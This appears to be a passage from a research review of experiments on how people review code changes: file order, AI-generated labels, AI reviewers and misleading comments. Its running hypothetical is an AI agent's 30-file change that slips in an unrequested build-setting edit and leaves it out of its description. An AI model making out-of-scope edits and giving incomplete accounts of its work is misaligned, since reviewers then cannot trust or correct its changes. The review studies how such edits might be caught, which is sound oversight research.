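Reviewers spent almost the same time on patches labeled as human-written (350 seconds) and machine-written (348 seconds). They accepted 52% of the patches with the human label and 60% of those with the machine label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper reports that they looked more at the source code around the fix when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

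That would make sense, because repair programs of that period often produced patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. However, the main statistical result is not significant as printed. The paper reports F(1,5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the label had no effect. With the degrees of freedom given in brackets, 1 and 5, F would have to exceed 6.61 for p to fall below 0.05, and a value of 2.149 gives p of about 0.20.

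A misprint may explain this. Two similar papers with a co-author in common print their degrees of freedom in the same way, and their p-values roughly fit if the number printed second belongs first and the missing number is large. On that reading, the result here still has a p-value of about 0.06. The paper also reports p < 0.05 in a separate statistical test for source code, but it gives no statistical result for the extra time spent on test code. With only ten students, the shift from source code to test code is plausible but not established.

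*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 37 students reviewed 60 pull requests in a brain scanner, with 25 seconds for each. People had written all the changes, which averaged 2.7 lines, but each was shown with a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its supposed author. Among the 24 participants with complete gaze data, the picture had no significant effect on overall measures such as the number of fixations. Participants accepted 78% of changes shown with the computer's picture, 80% with a man's and 84% with a woman's.

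The other study, *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), used the same six jFreeChart bugs with 37 students. It labelled patches as high or low priority, and as written by a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior one on $40. Students spent 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 on low-priority ones. They looked more at the relevant tests when the priority was high, and more at the relevant methods when it was low. The patch author's seniority did not significantly affect the time spent, though the paper reports that students looked more at the relevant methods when the author was senior.

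Neither label significantly changed how many patches the students accepted or how often they were right. The evidence for the differences in time is also modest (p = 0.04), given that the study tested many outcomes. The paper needs careful reading because its methods section contains sentences from a different experiment, about help from GitHub's Copilot.

These experiments suggest that a label may redirect reviewers' attention without making them better at judging the code. They also gave reviewers little choice of where to look, since each jFreeChart patch repaired one class and the main alternative was its tests. In the invoicing change, a label that shifted reviewers' attention from the parser to the tests would still not lead them to the build configuration.

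### Code labelled as AI-generated

Khojah and colleagues ran the study most relevant to current tools. They recruited 32 software practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, from 20 organisations in two European countries. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes per file.

The files came from two popular open-source projects, and people had written all the code before ChatGPT or Copilot was available. The researchers shortened the files and planted bugs and examples of poor style. They chose seven segments, each between a couple of lines and 25 lines long, and labelled some of them as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. Each participant saw two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment labelled as AI-generated and others saw the same segment without a label.

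People fixated on labelled code for about 39% longer, by the model's estimate (95% range 9% to 75%). The effect was larger for complex code. People spent about 15 seconds on one six-line segment without the label and 5 seconds more with it. On a 25-line segment, they spent 15 seconds more with the label, an increase of 60%. There was little difference for very short segments.

Saccade length did not change, so the researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but were no more thorough. That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness, which is doubtful. Someone who reads a function line by line twice makes saccades of about the same length both times. Most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny, but it would show up only in the fixation time.

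It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from the belief that AI had written the code. The label was a block of comments with the tool's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the researchers highlighted the labelled segments on the screen. The unlabelled versions had no prompt or highlighting. The researchers had also told participants that company policy required staff to label AI-generated code, which may have made the labels seem important.

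Reading the extra text can't easily explain the whole effect. If people just read the comments and moved on, the added time should be similar for short and long segments, but it was greater for complex ones. Highlighting and prompts could still produce that pattern, because reviewers may look again at a highlighted block or check the code against the prompt, and both take longer when there is more code. A fairer comparison would highlight the same segment and describe the task in both versions, changing only whether the author was a person or an AI tool.

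The most important gap is that the researchers did not measure how many of the planted problems participants found, and told them their performance would not be assessed. Participants wrote review comments, so it might still be possible to count the problems they found. Until someone does, the experiment shows that a label can make reviewers spend extra seconds looking, but not whether the extra time helps them find problems.

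The result suggests that marking a segment may draw reviewers' attention to it, which would help if the mark were on an out-of-scope edit like the build edit. But when an agent writes the whole pull request, an "AI-generated" label applies to all 30 files and doesn't make any of them stand out.

### What reviewers say and where they look

Of the 32 practitioners, 20 said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. One engineer said, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." Khojah and colleagues contrast this with the longer fixation times and describe a gap between what reviewers intend and what they do. Many participants also said in the interviews that they had read labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades did not show this.

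The gap is probably real but may be smaller than it seems. The statistical estimate covers all 32 people and doesn't separate the 20 who reported no change from the 12 who said they had applied different criteria. The paper reports that the 20 still tended to glance at the labels or the labelled code, but it gives no separate figure for their extra time. A reviewer can also take longer while applying the same criteria.

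One test manager trusted AI-generated code more than human-written code and said they paid it little attention unless they had time to spare. But their gaze stayed longer on the labelled segments.

Ford and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked all 42 students which parts of the pages they had considered when deciding. Thirty-one mentioned the code and only one mentioned the contributor's picture, yet all 20 people in the gaze analysis had looked at the picture. They could have looked at it without considering it, so the students may have reported their reasons accurately while leaving out much of what they saw.

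In the study by Yabesi and colleagues, 68% of students said urgency had not influenced whether they accepted a patch. The acceptance rates, 56% for high priority and 50% for low, did not differ significantly, so they give no strong reason to doubt the students. Yabesi and colleagues describe the participants as unaware of how urgency affected them, but the effect was on how long they looked, and the students' answer was about acceptance.

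People can also be wrong about the code itself. In the brain-scanner study by Huang and colleagues, human programmers wrote all the changes, and the researchers assigned the author pictures at random. Participants still made 23 remarks that the changes presented as machine-generated were worse than those presented as human-written, and 8 that they were better.

A survey can be useful for learning what reviewers care about, but it is a poor way to find out which files they read, because someone who says they check every file may sincerely be describing how they think a review should go.

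### Checking code against the prompt

Khojah and colleagues found that the prompt mattered more in their experiment than they had expected. They had included it mainly to make the label look realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants said they had used it. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code did what the prompt asked. Two did both.

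Eye tracking showed that people who used the prompt as documentation read it and then moved on to the code, while those who used it as a requirement kept looking back and forth between the two. Some in the second group also asked whether the mistake was in the code or in what the author had requested.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, saw the same back-and-forth movement. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair code that Copilot had written for three small Java programs. The prompts appeared as comments in the code. Moving between code and comments was among the most common patterns in the recordings, and participants said they had to match the code to the prompt. One found the switching annoying.

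Half the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised. Those who knew fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for those who didn't (p = 0.04), but they also had a higher mental workload. The difference in bugs fixed is better evidence than extra looking time because it suggests that knowing where code came from helps people deal with its faults. However, participants could run the programs and were told to repair them, while reviewers often don't run or repair the code they check. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the sample had only 28 people.

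Reviewers have to compare the change with the request to find out-of-scope edits, so it is encouraging that some do this without being told. A reviewer can start from the request and check that the code satisfies it, or start from each piece of code and ask which part of the request it serves. The invoicing change passes the first check because British dates now work, but only the second check leads the reviewer to ask why a date fix needed a new build setting.

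The experiment by Khojah and colleagues couldn't show whether people make the second comparison. Every labelled segment came with a prompt that had supposedly produced it, so none was equivalent to the build edit. The prompt also appeared right above the code, whereas a reviewer of the invoicing change would have to remember the customer's complaint, or return to it, while reading 30 files.

### Small tasks and large diffs

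None of these nine studies used a large agent-written diff spread over many files:

| Study | People | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues; Peterson and colleagues | 18 | Java methods of 9 to 80 lines, to summarise |
| Kevic and colleagues | 22 | A 38,000-line program, to fix bugs |
| Ford and colleagues | 42, with gaze analysed for 20 | One commit with a short test |
| Huang and colleagues | 37, with complete gaze data for 24 | Changes of fewer than 10 lines in one or two files |
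| Bertram and colleagues | 10 | Patches of 8 to 76 lines |
| Yabesi and colleagues | 37 | The same six bug fixes |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 | Copilot's code in three small programs, to repair |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | New files of about 77 lines |

Only Tang and colleagues used code from a modern AI tool, and their participants were repairing programs, not reviewing a diff. Khojah and colleagues avoided mixed changes and dependencies between files so that nothing except the label would make people favour one part of the code. That was sensible for their question, but it removed the choices a reviewer of a large change has to make about which files to open, in what order, and when to stop.

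The findings about reading within a file probably carry over best to large changes written by AI agents. People are likely to follow variables and spend less time per line on longer code, whoever wrote it. The percentages for different parts of a page are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how much code there is to read. The studies of labels may become outdated quickly, since reviewers' expectations of AI-written code in 2026 differ from what students expected of a repair program in 2020.

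A study of the invoicing change would need to mark every hunk as an area of interest, record which files each reviewer opened, and ask reviewers at the end which edits the issue didn't require. If most reviewers never opened `tools/build.yaml`, moving it up the list might help. If they opened the file but their eyes never stopped on the changed line, the display would need fixing. If they looked at the line for several seconds without objecting, they might need an explanation of what the setting does.

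## Experiments on the order and layout of a diff

In the invoicing change, `tools/build.yaml` is the 29th of 30 files. Moving it to the top would help if reviewers check the first files in a list more carefully than the last ones. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether they do. They counted review comments in real projects, then ran an experiment that put the same bug in either the first file or the last.

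In an earlier study that Bacchelli (2022) summarises, more than half of reviews began with the first file shown. Reviewers followed the list less closely after that, with just under 40% of their moves between files going to the next one down.

### Comments by position

The comment counts came from 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of these had a review comment from a person. The researchers ignored replies within a discussion and focused on pull requests with ten files or fewer. Files near the top received more comments than files near the bottom.

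A file's position is correlated with other factors that affect comments, though. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment on them less anyway. Fregnan and colleagues therefore modelled whether a file gets any comment and, if it does, how many, controlling for the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting and whether the file is a test. Later files still received fewer comments. According to the printed coefficients, going from the top of the list to the bottom lowers the odds of any comment by up to 29%, while being a test lowers them by about 51%, so the type of file seems to have mattered more than its position.

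*Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses the same data and puts the decline at about 16% for each successive file. The post's model explains 36% of the variation in comments, and its author treats the model as a rough guide.

Files that appear later in a diff may get fewer comments even if reviewers read them just as closely. For example, a reviewer who sees the same mistake in five files may comment only on the first. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests for such comments and found them in only eight. Developers may also name their files in a way that puts the more debatable code first, and only an experiment can rule that out.

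### The same bug, first or last

For the experiment, the researchers wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw these two files in swapped positions. The researchers swapped them by renaming them, so the list was always alphabetical. They asked participants to review as they normally would and didn't mention the bugs.

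One bug was a corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break`, the statement that ends one branch of a Java `switch`. Without it, an order shipped to the UK also ran the instructions for all other countries, and the shipping cost doubled.

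The analysis covers 106 people:

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected whether reviewers found the corner-case bug, but they see no effect for the missing `break`. They suggest that the corner case takes more mental effort to find, because the reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and spot the mismatch between them. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that people can recognise without understanding the program.

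That is plausible, but the numbers are small, and the difference between the results for the two bugs could easily be chance (p is roughly 0.25). The 95% range for the missing `break`, calculated from the counts, runs from an effect in the opposite direction to one slightly larger than the corner-case estimate.

Comparing each person's results on the two bugs makes better use of the data, since everyone reviewed one bug in each position. Of the 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So position probably matters on average for bugs like these.

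File position is still a poor guide to who will find a bug. The Shape of Code reports that having the bug in the first file helped reviewers find it about as much as three years of Java experience did, but its model explained almost none of the variation between reviews. Differences between reviewers, and luck, must account for most of that variation.

The researchers also recorded which files were on screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, a statistically significant difference. However, several files can be visible at once, and the first is presumably on screen while people are still getting started.

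Afterwards, 73% of participants said position had not affected whether they found the corner-case bug. They may be right, although Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe and what happens. If moving the file changes the result for about 25 people in 100, as the percentages suggest, then the other 75 are right to say it made no difference to them. Developers seem more worried about order in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and nearly two thirds were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs.

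### What "64% lower odds" means

The paper's main result is that developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case bug when its file came last than when it came first. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. With the file first, 34 people found the bug and 22 missed it, so the odds were 1.55. With the file last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, so the odds were 0.56.

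The chance of finding the bug falls by less than 64%, and by how much depends on where it starts. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding some bug in the first file, so the odds are 1. Lowering them by 64% leaves 0.36. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.36 / 1.36 is about 26%. An easy bug and a hard one would fare differently:

| Chance when first | Odds when first | Odds when last | Chance when last |
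|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3.24 | 76% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4% |

Later papers have misreported this result. Rahman and colleagues write in one place that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, and in another that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) repeats the second version. Both versions treat odds as probabilities and omit that the 64% figure applies to only one of the two bugs.

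In the experiment, 61% of people found the corner-case bug when its file came first, and 36% found it when the file came last. They were therefore 41% less likely to find it when the file came last, or 69% more likely to find it when the file came first. The figure in "64% more likely" is close to 69% only by coincidence. For both bugs together, people found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last, so they were 43% more likely to find a bug in the first file.

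### Attention and working memory

Fregnan and colleagues offer two possible causes. The first is attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence and so remember them less well. The second is limited working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it. Reviewers may use up their working memory on the first files and have too little left for the last.

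The best evidence on working memory comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small change and two larger ones to a text editor. Forty-five of them also took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

Some of the planted defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer had to combine several parts of the code to find them. In one, a call passed two values in the wrong order, which a reviewer could notice only by comparing the call with the method's definition in another file. People with better working memory found more delocalized defects, though the correlation was modest (0.24 on a scale from -1 to 1). For defects visible in one place, it was -0.01. Good working memory seemed necessary for finding many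 delocalized defects but didn't guarantee success, and the time people spent was a stronger predictor.

This counts against working memory as the explanation for the position effect. The corner-case bug was a few lines from the documentation it contradicted, in the same function, so it was close to being a defect visible in one place, and memory made no difference for defects of that type. Working memory also limits how much people can hold in mind at one moment, so it isn't obvious why a reviewer who has finished the first file should have less of it for the fifth, unless they are still trying to remember the first.

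A gradual loss of attention or effort fits better. Baum and colleagues randomised which of the two larger changes came first. People spent 30 minutes on the first and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. They found about a fifth fewer defects in 30% less time, so the drop may come more from stopping sooner than from reading badly. Some of the saved time may also reflect growing familiarity with the program.

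Another possible explanation is satisfaction of search, in which finding one problem makes people more likely to miss the next. Fregnan and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Twenty-six participants found both bugs, and about 25 would be expected to if finding one did not affect the chance of finding the other.

### Grouping related code

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, propose that a review tool should put related parts, such as a method and the code that calls it, next to each other and show information before the reviewer needs it. Their later experiment with the 50 developers also tested this theory by showing them the larger changes in orders that the theory rates among the best or the worst.

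The results are inconclusive. In the group of 18 people for whom both orders kept each file in one piece, the median was 8.7 defects found per hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse (p = 0.11). In the two other comparisons, the differences were smaller or pointed in conflicting directions. The researchers had aimed for at least 60 participants but got 50, whom they had to split into three groups. Twenty-six people rated the change in the worse order as more complicated and 13 said the opposite, so the order may affect how hard a review feels.

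Under the theory, an unrelated edit, such as an out-of-scope change, should not go between two related ones, but the theory doesn't cover whether it should come before or after them. In the invoicing example, the parser and its callers belong together, and the build edit could go first or last in the list. Fregnan and colleagues compared these two positions.

*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) reports that putting the largest changes first did better than alphabetical order at bringing problematic files to the top of past reviews. This ordering may help reviewers find some problems, but it wouldn't help them notice a two-line build edit.

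### Reading the tests first

GitHub advises reviewing the tests in agent-written pull requests before the application code. The argument for this order is that tests show what the code is supposed to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to evaluating this advice.

Ninety-two developers completed 154 reviews, according to the paper, although its breakdown by reading order adds up to 183. They reviewed two changes to a small Java project, into which the researchers had put bugs and maintainability issues such as misleading names. Some people saw the tests first, some saw the production code first (the code that users actually run), and some saw only the production code. These are the average shares of problems they found:

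| Type of problem | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability issues in the tests | 18% | 13% |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% |

The two groups differ significantly in the first and last rows but not in the middle two. Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests, but missed more of the maintainability issues in production code. They took about 7 minutes, compared with 6.5 for those who started with production code, which was not a significant difference. So reading the tests first mostly shifted reviewers' attention from production code to the tests, rather than increasing it overall.

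The paper also describes its results as 71% lower and almost 250% higher "chances" of finding a problem. These figures are again changes in odds, and the coefficient printed in the paper gives an increase of about 225%, not almost 250%.

Part of the effect may come from the tool, which showed one kind of code at a time and made reviewers press a button to see the other. Reviewers who pressed it late, or not at all, would miss problems in the second kind, whichever kind came first. The difference might be smaller on a GitHub page, where both kinds appear in one long list.

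The loss in production code is a concern for anyone looking for out-of-scope changes. Spadini and colleagues give "a function that does more than what it was supposed to do" as an example of a maintainability issue, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to an unrequested edit. However, the finding is based on only five maintainability issues across the two changes.

In the invoicing change, a reviewer who starts with the tests has to read 11 files and 410 lines before reaching the date parser. They would discover early that nine of those files have nothing to do with dates, which might make them suspicious of the rest of the change. Reading the tests first might also use up the time they had meant to spend on the rest.

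Many reviewers don't choose an order. In a separate survey by Spadini and colleagues, 35% of those who didn't start with the tests said they followed the order in which the tool showed the files. Two interviewees gave the sensible reason that jumping between files makes it easier to skip one by accident.

### Split and unified views

Review tools can display a diff in two ways. A split view puts the old code on the left and the new code on the right. A unified view uses one column, with the removed lines above the lines that replace them.

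The choice between split and unified views seems to matter little, as far as anyone has measured. In *An Eye-Tracking Study on the Use of Split/Unified Code Change Views* (2023), 12 people looked for bugs in two commits, using both of GitHub's views. None of the differences the study examined between the views was statistically significant, including those behind its report of less visual strain with the unified view. The paper suggests that the effort saved with that view could lead to more thorough reading and more bugs found. An experiment with 12 people could only have detected a large difference, so a small advantage for either view remains possible.

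Cossio Chavalier, Sandoval Alcocer and Bergel ran a controlled experiment on how well people judge commits in the two views and also found no significant difference (*Assessing textual source code comparison*).

The view could in principle affect whether reviewers look at the old code, but for an edit as short as the one in `tools/build.yaml`, both views show the old line next to the new one. A reviewer who reaches the edit can see both lines without scrolling.

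### From five short files to thirty long ones

Someone who reads the invoicing change from top to bottom passes 1,564 changed lines before reaching the build edit. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, about 200 lines came before the last file. Position effects should be worse over the longer distance, but it is unclear by how much.

The experiment doesn't show how file position affects review in longer diffs, because it measured only the first and last positions in a list of five files. If only being last matters, 36% of reviewers would find a corner-case bug at the bottom of 30 files, the same as at the bottom of five. If each extra file instead cuts the chance of finding the bug by about 22%, only about 1 reviewer in 1,000 would find it in file 29. Both assumptions fit the data equally well. The second is surely too pessimistic, since in large-scale records files at position 30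 are only slightly more likely to need a later bug fix than files at position 1.

Reviewers seem to miss more in larger changes, wherever the defect is. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, 76% of people noticed two swapped values in a change of 31 lines. In a change of 490 lines, 36% of those who reviewed it as their first large change noticed a similar swap. The comparison is imperfect because the defects weren't identical and the small change always came first. People with weaker working memory didn't suffer noticeably more from the extra size, so the cause may be lower motivation or faster reading rather than mental overload. Whatever the cause, the result supports splitting a large change by purpose.

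The number of files may also affect the order in which people review them. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, found that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests. Among those pull requests, comments followed alphabetical order more closely when reviewers commented on more files. If people rely on the tool's order when there is a lot to read, a file's position could matter more in a change of 30 files than in one of five.

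The participants were probably also more diligent than a busy reviewer. Fregnan and colleagues excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it removes the people most likely to approve a change after reading the first few files. The five files were also alike in length and language, and nothing about them suggested that one was safe to skip, as the name of a build file or lockfile might.

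Both planted bugs were also mistakes in the code itself. A reviewer had to compare the code with a comment just above it to find the corner-case bug. To object to the build edit, a reviewer has to compare a working line with an issue on another page. If people stop making such comparisons towards the end of a list, a late position should reduce detection of unrequested edits at least as much as it did for the corner-case bug. An experiment to test this would need to place a working but unrequested edit first for some reviewers and last for others.

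## Experiments on text that comes with a change

Moving `tools/build.yaml` up the file list means a reviewer reaches it sooner. Text beside the diff could give the reviewer a reason to open or skip the file. That text might come from the agent that wrote the change, a colleague who has already commented, or an AI reviewer.

### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an early experiment on AI reviews. Twenty-nine developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, into which the researchers had put faults such as duplicated code, wrong documentation and logic errors. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developer had no existing review to start from. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), which they could edit, delete or add to. In the rest, they started from a review that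 correctly identified every planted fault. The researchers had written this review and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, but they told participants it had been generated automatically.

| | No review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
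| Time taken (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews made the final reviews longer without helping developers report more of the planted faults. Most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted faults an average of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. The differences in time and in reviewers' confidence were not statistically significant. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviews likewise did not report less difficulty keeping up with their review work.

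The result on planted faults is imprecise, since the printed coefficient is compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of reporting a fault. Still, the 50% that developers reported with the review is lower than one might expect, because ChatGPT had already named 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as people did without help, they would have reported about 71%. Perhaps they searched less on their own. The faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

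*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect reviewers' attention. The evidence is in the last row of the table: each developer commented on about as many lines with an automated review as without one, but with the review, different developers' comments clustered in the same places, mostly those named in the review.

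The procedure explains some of this clustering. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept an average of 7.1 of its 8.8 issues, and the comments they kept count towards the lines covered. Two people who keep most of the same text will have comments on the same lines, wherever else they looked. The researchers logged editor activity but did not track gaze.

The complete review, a correct list of four problems, doesn't seem to have stopped developers from looking for more, though the comparison is rough. Those who received it kept all four problems and added 5.6 issues on average. Those without help reported an average of 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted faults, so they found between five and six others.

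Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a current AI reviewer would probably name more of the planted faults, but it might still miss the build edit. The researchers gave ChatGPT a whole program and asked for a detailed review, without telling it what the author's task was. Without that information, an AI reviewer can't recognise an out-of-scope change, and neither can the person relying on it.

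Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the human has finished their own. This would keep the automated review from influencing where the human looks, but they didn't test that order, and it would probably take longer. It also conflicts with how some developers use these tools, since respondents in *Level Up!* said that AI reviews helped them decide where to focus.

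### Explanations, trust and accuracy

An AI reviewer can also recommend accepting or rejecting a change and explain why. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, compared three levels of explanation. They recruited 34 people online, about half of them working developers, and showed each person nine real pull requests that GPT-4o had reviewed, each with fewer than 55 changed lines. For three pull requests, participants saw only GPT-4o's recommendation. For another three, they also saw its reasons in a list of comments beside the code. For the remaining three, the page highlighted the relevant code as well, and a longer explanation appeared when participants pointed at it.

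| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and highlighted explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants reported the most trust in the version with full explanations, but they most often followed the version with plain reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives people more to object to. In written answers, participants expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning only when they had the full explanations.

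The researchers see this extra questioning as a possible sign of better-informed decisions, but their data don't support that. Every recommendation matched the project maintainers' actual decision, so the study counted anyone who overruled the AI as wrong. People were less accurate with full explanations than with plain reasons, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also paired some pull requests with some versions more often than others, so the differences may partly reflect which changes people saw.

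Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch its mistakes. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed correction to it. The correction was wrong for some participants, who accepted it more often when the code was complex. Whether the correction was labelled as the work of a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

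So reviewers may rely on ready-made suggestions most when the code is hard to check. A 30-file change is hard to check, though more because it is long and varied than because its logic is complicated.

### A comment from an earlier reviewer

Most review tools show each comment to later reviewers immediately. Academic journals usually keep referees' reports apart so that one referee doesn't sway another, and code review might need the same protection. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether earlier comments sway later reviewers, using 85 developers, most of them professional programmers.

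Each developer reviewed one of two small Java changes. Each change had three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then checked who found the remaining two bugs. They expected the comment to help developers find the other bug of the same kind and to distract them from the third.

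The comment on one change was about a missing check for `null`, Java's marker for an absent value. Reviewers rarely look for this problem in a function's inputs because they expect the calling code to have checked them. The comment on the other change was about a corner case, which reviewers usually look for.

| Subject of the comment | Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | p |
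|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing `null` check | Another missing `null` check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | <0.001 |
| Missing `null` check | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.275 |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.344 |
| Corner case | Missing `null` check | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.73 |

The comment about `null` made reviewers about five times as likely to find the second `null` bug. (The paper's figure of 12 times is an odds ratio.) The comment about the corner case made no clear difference, although half the reviewers who saw it and found the second corner case said it had influenced them extremely.

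Neither comment significantly reduced the number of people who found the other kind of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, and see no reason to hide them. They seem right about the benefit, but the evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of people who saw a comment found the other kind of bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11.

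For out-of-scope changes, the result is encouraging. Reviewers may not think to look for an edit that nobody asked for, just as they may not think to look for a missing `null` check. If a colleague had commented "The issue didn't ask for library upgrades" on the lockfile, the next reviewer might check other files for unrequested edits, including the build configuration. Nobody has tested this, and a second unrequested edit may be harder to recognise than a second missing check, because the two `null` bugs looked alike, while 820 lines of version numbers look nothing like a one-line change to a release setting.

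The experiment may also explain why a single human comment and a long AI review could affect people differently. One comment about an unusual problem suggests something new to look for, while nine comments spread over a program may make people think someone has already checked it.

### What the author writes

Researchers have run fewer experiments on authors' descriptions of their changes than on reviewers' comments. The experiment closest to the case of an inaccurate agent description didn't use diffs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result meets some condition. Half the assertions were wrong, and participants had to judge whether each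 one described its function correctly.

The researchers kept each assertion fixed and varied the comment explaining it. Some comments were accurate, some added a condition that wasn't in the assertion, some omitted one that was, and some did both. Some assertions had no comment. In one example, the assertion required a list to be sorted and free of duplicates, but the comment mentioned only the sorting.

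Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, with about equal confidence in both cases. Comments gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate comments lowered the odds of a right judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones. Someone who is right 62% of the time with an accurate comment would be right 49% of the time with an inaccurate one. Compared with no comment, inaccurate comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

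The comment that leaves out a condition resembles the agent's description of the invoicing change, which is accurate but omits the build edit. However, a participant could compare one line of code with one line of text and had to give an answer, while a reviewer of 30 files can approve the change without comparing the description with the code. An omission could therefore have a larger effect in code review, because it can keep reviewers from opening a file as well as mislead them about its contents.

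The text that comes with a change can also affect how people judge code they have read. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and a label gave the author's rank as junior or very senior. Engineers rated the same code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when the author was labeled very senior. The statement about AI use had no detectable effect on any rating, and neither the statement nor the label changed how many comments engineers left.

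Some engineers may have overlooked the statement about AI, and the researchers didn't ask everyone whether they had read it. Some had, because their written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews when the author had supposedly used it, compared with 7 of 236 otherwise. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the paper's outcomes are ratings and comment counts, so the experiment doesn't show whether engineers were more likely to miss a senior author's bugs.

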